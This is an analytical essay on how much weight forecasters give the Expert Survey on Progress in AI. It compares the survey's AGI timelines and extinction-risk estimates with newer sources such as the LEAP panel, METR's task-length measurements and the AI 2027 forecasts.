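Grace replies that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please any particular funder. Much of the survey's funding goes to the respondents. She thinks it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing non-response bias and then feel obliged to introduce bias for the donors.

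That is a good answer to anyone who suspects her of tampering with the results. But people who worry about extinction are also more likely to ask about it, and any survey that asks about it will produce a number for the headlines. Dietterich made a partly similar complaint, that the questions focused on how much people should worry, when policy needs a careful analysis of each risk. Grace told the magazine that at least one survey should ask about existential risk, though not to the exclusion of everything else. The 2023 survey also asked about nearer dangers, and respondents were most concerned about false information.

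O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London took a more open approach in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). In the summer of 2024, they asked AI researchers to name the one thing that most worried them about AI, and sorted 3,718 replies into categories. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6% of replies, followed by misuse and misinformation, while 3.4% named existential risk.

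O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the 2023 ESPAI for treating researchers as people with special knowledge of the future, and argue that asking for probabilities reveals very little about their diversity or uncertainty. The second criticism is hard to accept in full, because Grace and colleagues published the spread of answers as well as the medians, and found that 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. But open questions let people raise concerns that a questionnaire's designers never considered.

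Grace compared the two surveys in 2025, after the London team's first results had appeared. She pointed out that the team's sample was 53% larger than hers but had a response rate of only 4%. The team reports a rate of 7.6% because it counts everyone who started the questionnaire, while Grace's figure matches the 4,260 responses that the team analysed.

| | London survey, 2024 | ESPAI, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
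| People contacted | 99,516 | 18,459 |
| Started, or answered anything | 7.6% | 15% |
| Finished, or reached the last question | 5.3% | 14% |
| Responses analysed | 4,260 | 2,778 |
| Payment offered | None | $50 |

ESPAI's response rate was about twice as high by the first measure and more than two and a half times as high by the second. Grace also objected that the London team had not been transparent about whom it surveyed and had apparently excluded 20% of the completed questionnaires. The 2026 paper partly answers both points. The team invited randomly selected people who had posted AI papers on the server arXiv, and kept only completed questionnaires whose respondents had ticked a consent box. The paper acknowledges that some self-selection is likely but does not measure it.

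Karanam, a member of the team, presented the findings as evidence against widespread concern in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, which is subtitled "our survey suggests not". The 3.4% can't support that conclusion, because respondents could name only one greatest worry. Somebody who gives extinction a 5% chance may still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. The answers show people's priorities but are little evidence of how likely they think any of the dangers are.

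The 3.4% also depends on the team's categories, which separated existential risk from alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Together the five categories come to at most 12%, still a small minority. The two surveys don't contradict each other, because a researcher can consider a catastrophe possible without thinking about it much. The median of 5% among people who had barely considered the subject suggests that many researchers do.

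### Whether anyone can estimate 5%

People are bad at estimating small probabilities, and the survey did not help respondents do it. Grace and colleagues describe a study by Ezra Karger and others in which some college graduates saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, before estimating existential risk from AI in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were lower than those of the other graduates by a factor of almost a million, a reduction that would turn 5% into about one in 20 million.

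Grace doubts that anything like this happened in her survey. A person whose real estimate was 0.0001% would naturally round it to 0% or 1%, not to 5%. Many respondents gave 10%, 25% or 50%, and it would be strange if these were all confused attempts to express a tiny chance too. She knows of only one study that found such a large effect. She would also expect further thought to correct a simple mistake about small numbers, but respondents who had thought a lot about the effects of very capable machines gave similar or slightly higher numbers.

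Her rounding argument works for respondents who have an estimate in mind before they see the question, but many probably don't. Someone who has barely thought about extinction may write 5% to mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out", and might write "1 in 10,000" to express the same attitude if the question invited it. Grace and colleagues accept in their paper that a similar effect could apply "at some scale". AI Impacts could test for it by giving a random half of the next round's respondents the lightning example and the "1 in X" format. Until somebody does this, the possible effect of the question's wording remains the strongest objection to using the 5% as an estimate of risk.

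The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor took the objection further in a 2024 essay, arguing that probabilities of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, and astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact from physics. Extinction caused by AI has no past cases and no accepted theory, so in their view forecasters have only personal judgment, and expressing it as a number makes it look more rigorous than it is. Nobody can identify which forecasters have good judgment either, because nobody has a track record of predicting extinctions. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that governments should choose policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates, including very low ones.

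Grace replies to this kind of argument that people had often claimed nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk, and that even unreliable guesses are enough to disprove this. She also argues that guessing is unavoidable, because a government that decides to leave a technology alone has implicitly guessed that the danger is small. The guesses of many well-informed people, she adds, are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge.

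Her first point is hard to dispute, but it makes the survey evidence about researchers' views rather than about the risk itself. Her second shows that governments have to make judgments about the future, but they can do so without a single probability. Grace herself advises treating the forecasts as rough estimates and responding with urgent further analysis instead of "acting on the exact numbers", which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

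They still disagree about expensive measures, such as a long halt to AI development, that might be worth their cost if the risk is 5% but not if it is one in 20 million. The survey can't settle that disagreement while nobody knows how much its answers depend on the format of the question. Cheaper measures don't require an agreed probability. For example, the British government, whose 2023 paper Narayanan helped review, could recommend more research without choosing one.

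## 2023 to 2026: how much weight forecasters still give the survey's dates

Forecasters still cite the ESPAI dates, but those who explain their reasoning rarely rely on them. The most recently published date for HLMI, 2047, comes from answers researchers gave in October 2023. Most people who want a current estimate now use sources that are updated more often. They use the survey instead as evidence that a broad range of AI researchers consider human-level AI possible within a few decades.

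### From a 2025 review to a 2026 discussion

A review for the charity 80,000 Hours shows the change. In March 2025, *When do experts expect AGI to arrive?* (Todd, 2025) compared forecasts from five groups: heads of AI companies, published AI researchers, users of the prediction website Metaculus, and two sets of superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting world events). The researchers' dates came from the 2023 ESPAI round, which gave a 25% chance of HLMI by the early 2030s and a 50% chance by 2047. A later version of the review, *Shrinking AGI timelines*, uses a newer Metaculus forecast but the same ESPAI dates.

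The review describes HLMI as AI that does every task "better or more cheaply" than people. The survey's definition uses "and" instead of "or", so a machine that did poor work cheaply would not have counted. The review also gives a 20% chance of full automation of labor by 2079, whereas Adamczewski's reanalysis, using the survey's usual method, put the 20% point at 2051. Todd doesn't explain the difference.

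Neither slip matters much, because Todd hardly uses the dates. He is "sceptical about their specific numbers" and concludes only that a significant fraction of researchers saw something like AGI as a realistic near-term possibility. He argues that if 30% of experts thought an aeroplane would explode, their disagreement with the rest would not be a reason to board it. That argument depends on a sizeable minority giving early dates, and would work equally well if the average were 2047 or 2070. He puts "some weight" on all five groups but doesn't say how much.

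Sixteen months later, Wiblin wrote *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* for the same charity. He discusses seven kinds of evidence, including AI companies' revenue, the length of tasks that AI can complete and the performance of shops run by AI, but never mentions ESPAI. He thinks fully automated AI research could plausibly arrive in 2028, but sees a real chance of a slower path that lasts until the mid-2030s. Leaving out the survey doesn't imply a judgment of it, since he was asking what people had learned in 2026 and AI Impacts had published no new answers.

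### Why they discount it

Critics who discount the survey's dates most readily cite the 13-year move in the HLMI date between 2022 and 2023. Todd takes it as a sign that researchers were as surprised by ChatGPT as everyone else. But it is sensible to change a forecast after a surprise, and counting in years makes the change look bigger than it was. The 2022 answers gave HLMI about a 40% chance by 2050, and the 2023 answers gave it 50% by 2047. A rise of about ten percentage points moved the date by 13 years because the curve climbs slowly around its middle. The date for a 10% chance moved by only two years, from 2029 to 2027.

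A user of the survey should worry more that the next change in its dates seems predictable. Todd lists among the researchers' weaknesses that they "would probably give earlier answers in 2025". Someone who expects the next round to produce an earlier date, and thinks the researchers will have good reason for it, should already be using a date earlier than 2047.

Framing effects are a better reason to distrust any single date from the survey. In 2023, asking for years instead of probabilities moved the 50% date for HLMI by 17 years, more than the change that made news. The gap between HLMI and FAOL was four times the size of that 17-year shift. Grace and colleagues write that such effects suggest even the aggregate answer to a question is "not an accurate guide". They recommend combining the survey with hardware trends, economic analysis and the views of forecasting experts.

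Todd also raises the familiar objection that AI researchers aren't trained forecasters. This is true, but people with good forecasting records usually know less about the technology.

### The mathematics forecast

Respondents have also underestimated progress on particular tasks. In 2023, the survey asked when AI would be able to solve long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. It counted this as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. The aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2050.

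On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem about how the prime numbers are distributed. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes him as saying he found it "working with Claude", Anthropic's AI model. He wrote the 17-million-line proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

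The maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). Dozens of them had compiled the code, and several independent checking programs had accepted it. Two further tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved is the Riemann hypothesis as the library states it, which rules out a valid proof of the wrong statement.

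So AI helped solve such a problem three years after the survey, whereas respondents had expected it to take 27. The milestone may have come even earlier, because Williams (2026) points out in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that OpenAI had released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September. The forecast was off by more than two decades, so it still looks far too late even if one objects that Alpöge took part in the work and the question was about what AI could do.

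How badly this reflects on the survey depends on how much chance respondents gave to an early date. If the yearly chance had been constant, a 50% chance within 27 years would imply

1 − 0.5^(3/27) ≈ 7%

within three years. A 7% event is surprising but not astonishing. The survey also had 39 tasks, and anyone looking for an error can pick the worst. Even if every forecast had been well calibrated, about three of the 39 tasks should have arrived within a ninth of the expected wait. Scoring the whole list would give a much fairer test than one famous theorem.

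The example is also weak evidence about HLMI. Respondents expected AI to solve the great mathematical problems in 2050, three years after machines could do everything else. In fact, the mathematics came first, while AI still did many ordinary jobs badly. The respondents seem to have misjudged how hard mathematics would be for AI compared with other work. When asked to write in an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, they also named computer and mathematical jobs more often than any other category.

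Wiblin had a different view of the order. In July 2026 he wrote that he would assume AI was going to be superhuman at mathematics and watch messier work instead. But he also wrote that the renaissance in AI mathematics he had once expected hadn't arrived, "at least not yet". It arrived within months, so following the latest evidence closely did not prevent this surprise.

### A panel that answers repeatedly

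The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in 2025, is the nearest thing to a replacement for ESPAI. The institute's chief scientist, Philip Tetlock, is known for measuring how well experts predict. Every month the panel's AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers answer a new set of questions. Superforecasters and members of the public answer too, and the institute reports each group separately.

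LEAP corrects two weaknesses of ESPAI. Many of LEAP's questions have answers within a year or two, so the institute can find out who was right. LEAP also follows the same people over time. In spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely importance in 2040 for the second time in nine months, on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. New respondents can't explain that change, but they might explain part of any change between ESPAI rounds.

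Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers that wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour. A footnote summarizes this as beating "top human performance", which is a higher bar. The institute asked how likely it was that most LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed and, if they did, in what year they would agree.

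The median expert gave an 80% chance and, if it happened, a median year of 2050. Superforecasters gave the same chance and 2047. These years are easy to misquote, because they leave out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. Roughly, for the experts,

P(agreed AGI by 2050) ≈ 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%.

To reach 50% overall, the conditional probability has to reach 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. The experts' conditional forecast reaches 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so the overall 50% date is around 2057. That is ten years later than the ESPAI date of 2047, although the target excludes physical work. The LEAP experts also had two and a half more years of evidence. Part of the difference may come from asking when a panel would agree that AGI existed, since agreement could lag behind the technology. In any case, LEAP doesn't support the view that 2047 is obviously too late.

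The institute has had its own trouble with wording. Its 2025 report stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance that by 2030 the world would most closely match a scenario of "rapid" AI progress. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the blogger titotal explained that the panelists had answered something else, namely what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose "rapid" in 2030. If someone believes that rapid progress has probability p, and expects a share a of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and a share b if it doesn't, the best answer to the institute's question is

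p × a + (1 − p) × b.

With p at 23%, a at 85% and b at 20%, that comes to 35%, so someone who saw a 23% chance of rapid progress should have answered 35%. Anyone who answered 23% probably thought rapid progress was less likely than that or had misread the question, as at least one superforecaster admitted doing.

The institute corrected the report, which now gives 23% as the expected share of panelists. It defended the format by arguing that anyone can count the panel's votes in 2030, while nobody can score a private opinion about whether progress was "rapid", and it said the report's main findings had other support. Both points are fair, but titotal's proposed remedy, asking for the plain probability as well as something that can be scored, would have required just one extra question. The 2026 AGI question still depends on a future panel vote.

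LEAP's experts have also underestimated near-term progress in AI. In late 2025 they forecast that the best score on a set of very hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five, but the institute had found the same tendency on three earlier benchmarks. Repeating a survey every month reveals such errors quickly but doesn't stop its members from underestimating AI.

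### Measuring tasks instead of asking people

METR, a research group, tests AI models rather than asking people for their opinions about the future. It gives the models software tasks that human professionals have timed and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. According to Wiblin, that length doubled every seven months until mid-2024 and has doubled every four months since. By July 2026 the best models often completed tasks that take a person 12 to 24 hours, and METR was running out of tasks long enough to test them.

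To get a date from this, a forecaster has to decide what length of task matters. Suppose that the best models could handle 16-hour tasks in July 2026 and that the length doubles every d months. They will reach tasks of H hours after

d × log₂(H/16)

months. For a full working year, about 2,000 hours, this gives November 2028 if d is four and August 2030 if d is seven. Nothing in METR's data shows that a year is the right length, or that any length amounts to doing every task better than people.

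Wiblin gives further reasons for caution. The tasks are clearly specified software work, which is what AI does best. The professionals who set the times were new to each program, and someone who knew it well might need only a tenth of the time. A model that succeeds half the time is also too unreliable for an employer. METR's rule of thumb is that, among tasks of the length at which a model succeeds half the time, it always completes a third, sometimes completes a third and never completes the rest.

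LEAP's panelists forecast a stricter version of the measure, which requires an 80% success rate. The best figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and gave 2030 as the median year for reaching eight hours. Each step multiplies the figure by about 2.3, yet the experts expected the first to take eight months and the second three or four years. They may have had a reason to expect a slowdown, or they may have answered each question without looking at the other, as ESPAI respondents seem to have done. Anthropic's Mythos model reached three hours and six minutes before the survey closed.

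The difficulty of getting from tasks to jobs may also help explain the oldest puzzle in ESPAI, why respondents put HLMI and the automation of all occupations decades apart. Wiblin reports that on an OpenAI test of well-defined tasks from 44 professions, graders preferred a human's answer to the best model's less than 5% of the time, although the graders were AI systems. Meanwhile, the bank balance of a real café in Stockholm run by an AI model fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. A researcher who pictured well-defined tasks when reading about HLMI, and work like running a café when reading about occupations, might have given such different dates. That would be an understandable misreading, but still a misreading, because the HLMI definition covers every task, including messy ones.

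### Small teams and individuals

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, publishes some of the earliest dates. 80,000 Hours reports that the scenario's forecast gave "superhuman coders" roughly a 25% chance of arriving in 2027. According to Epoch AI, Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, has put his median date for AGI at around 2031. Unlike a survey respondent, the group describes a mechanism that others can check, in which AI takes over AI research and its capabilities then surge. But the group has only a few authors, who influence one another, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent forecasters.

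Others expect a much longer wait. Wiblin writes that some people in the AI industry think superintelligence is 15 to 25 years away, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, has publicly argued for timelines of several decades. Epoch AI explains that Erdil and Lifland disagree less about how fast benchmark scores will rise than about what high scores mean for AI's ability to do real work. METR's graph therefore can't settle their disagreement, even if it gets steeper.

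Accuracy on short-term questions has not so far shown which HLMI dates are right either. Around the start of 2025, 421 people entered a forecasting contest run by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments. The contest asked about HLMI in ESPAI's words, and half of the entrants expected it by 2030. Their median forecasts of benchmark scores over the following year were mostly close, but they expected AI companies' revenue to reach $16 billion and it reached $30.4 billion. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* suggests that the accuracy on benchmarks would "naively" put the world on track for HLMI in 2030. But entrants who expected HLMI after 2030 forecast just as well, so the results don't favour either 2030 or a later date.

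The current forecasts concern quite different events:

| Forecaster | Made in | What has to exist | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people (HLMI) | 50% by 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | Machines that could do every occupation better and more cheaply (FAOL) | 50% by 2116 |
| AI Digest entrants | Around January 2025 | HLMI | Median 2030 |
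| AI Futures Project | 2025 | "Superhuman coders" | About 25% in 2027 |
| LEAP experts | Spring 2026 | A panel majority agreeing that AI beats 90th-percentile professionals at non-physical work | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters | Spring 2026 | The same | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
| Wiblin | July 2026 | Fully automated AI research and development | Plausible in 2028 |

Some of these forecasts are compatible. AI might take over AI research in 2028 and still need until 2047 to do everything else, if robotics or a shortage of computer chips held it back. The survey's HLMI date is towards the late end of the table, but LEAP's dates are as late or later. The outlier is the survey's FAOL date of 2116, which hardly anyone now defends as a forecast of when the technology will be ready.

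### The case for asking again

The best reason to keep consulting ESPAI is that it surveys people who didn't volunteer an interest in the subject. Metaculus users and the AI Digest's entrants chose to forecast AI, and company leaders have money at stake. AI Impacts invites everyone it can find who has published at the main conferences, most of whom work outside the leading laboratories. Listening only to the enthusiasts would give a badly distorted idea of what the field thinks. On an identical question, three quarters of the AI Digest's entrants gave HLMI more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, compared with 38% of ESPAI respondents who gave at least 10%.

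That comparison is possible because the definition stayed fixed. The gap between 2047 and 2030 must therefore reflect who answered, when they answered, or how the organisers combined the answers. Readers can't draw the same inference from a LEAP date and an AI Futures Project date, because the two dates refer to different things.

The surveys have also recorded changes in researchers' beliefs that nobody could reconstruct afterwards, and this record remains useful even if every date turns out to be wrong. In 2016, researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI to arrive 44 years earlier than those who had taken theirs in North America did. In 2023, they expected it only 11 years earlier than all other respondents did. In all three published rounds, most respondents thought that progress in their own area had sped up during their careers, but the share fell from 67% in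 2016 to 56% in 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, and recovered only to 60% in 2023.

None of this requires a forecaster to put much weight on 2047. A panel with scored questions or a direct measurement of performance is usually more informative than the survey about when AI will reach a given level. But ESPAI is still hard to replace for finding out whether the short timelines now common among forecasters have spread to the rest of the field, and the unpublished 2024 answers would be a good place to start.
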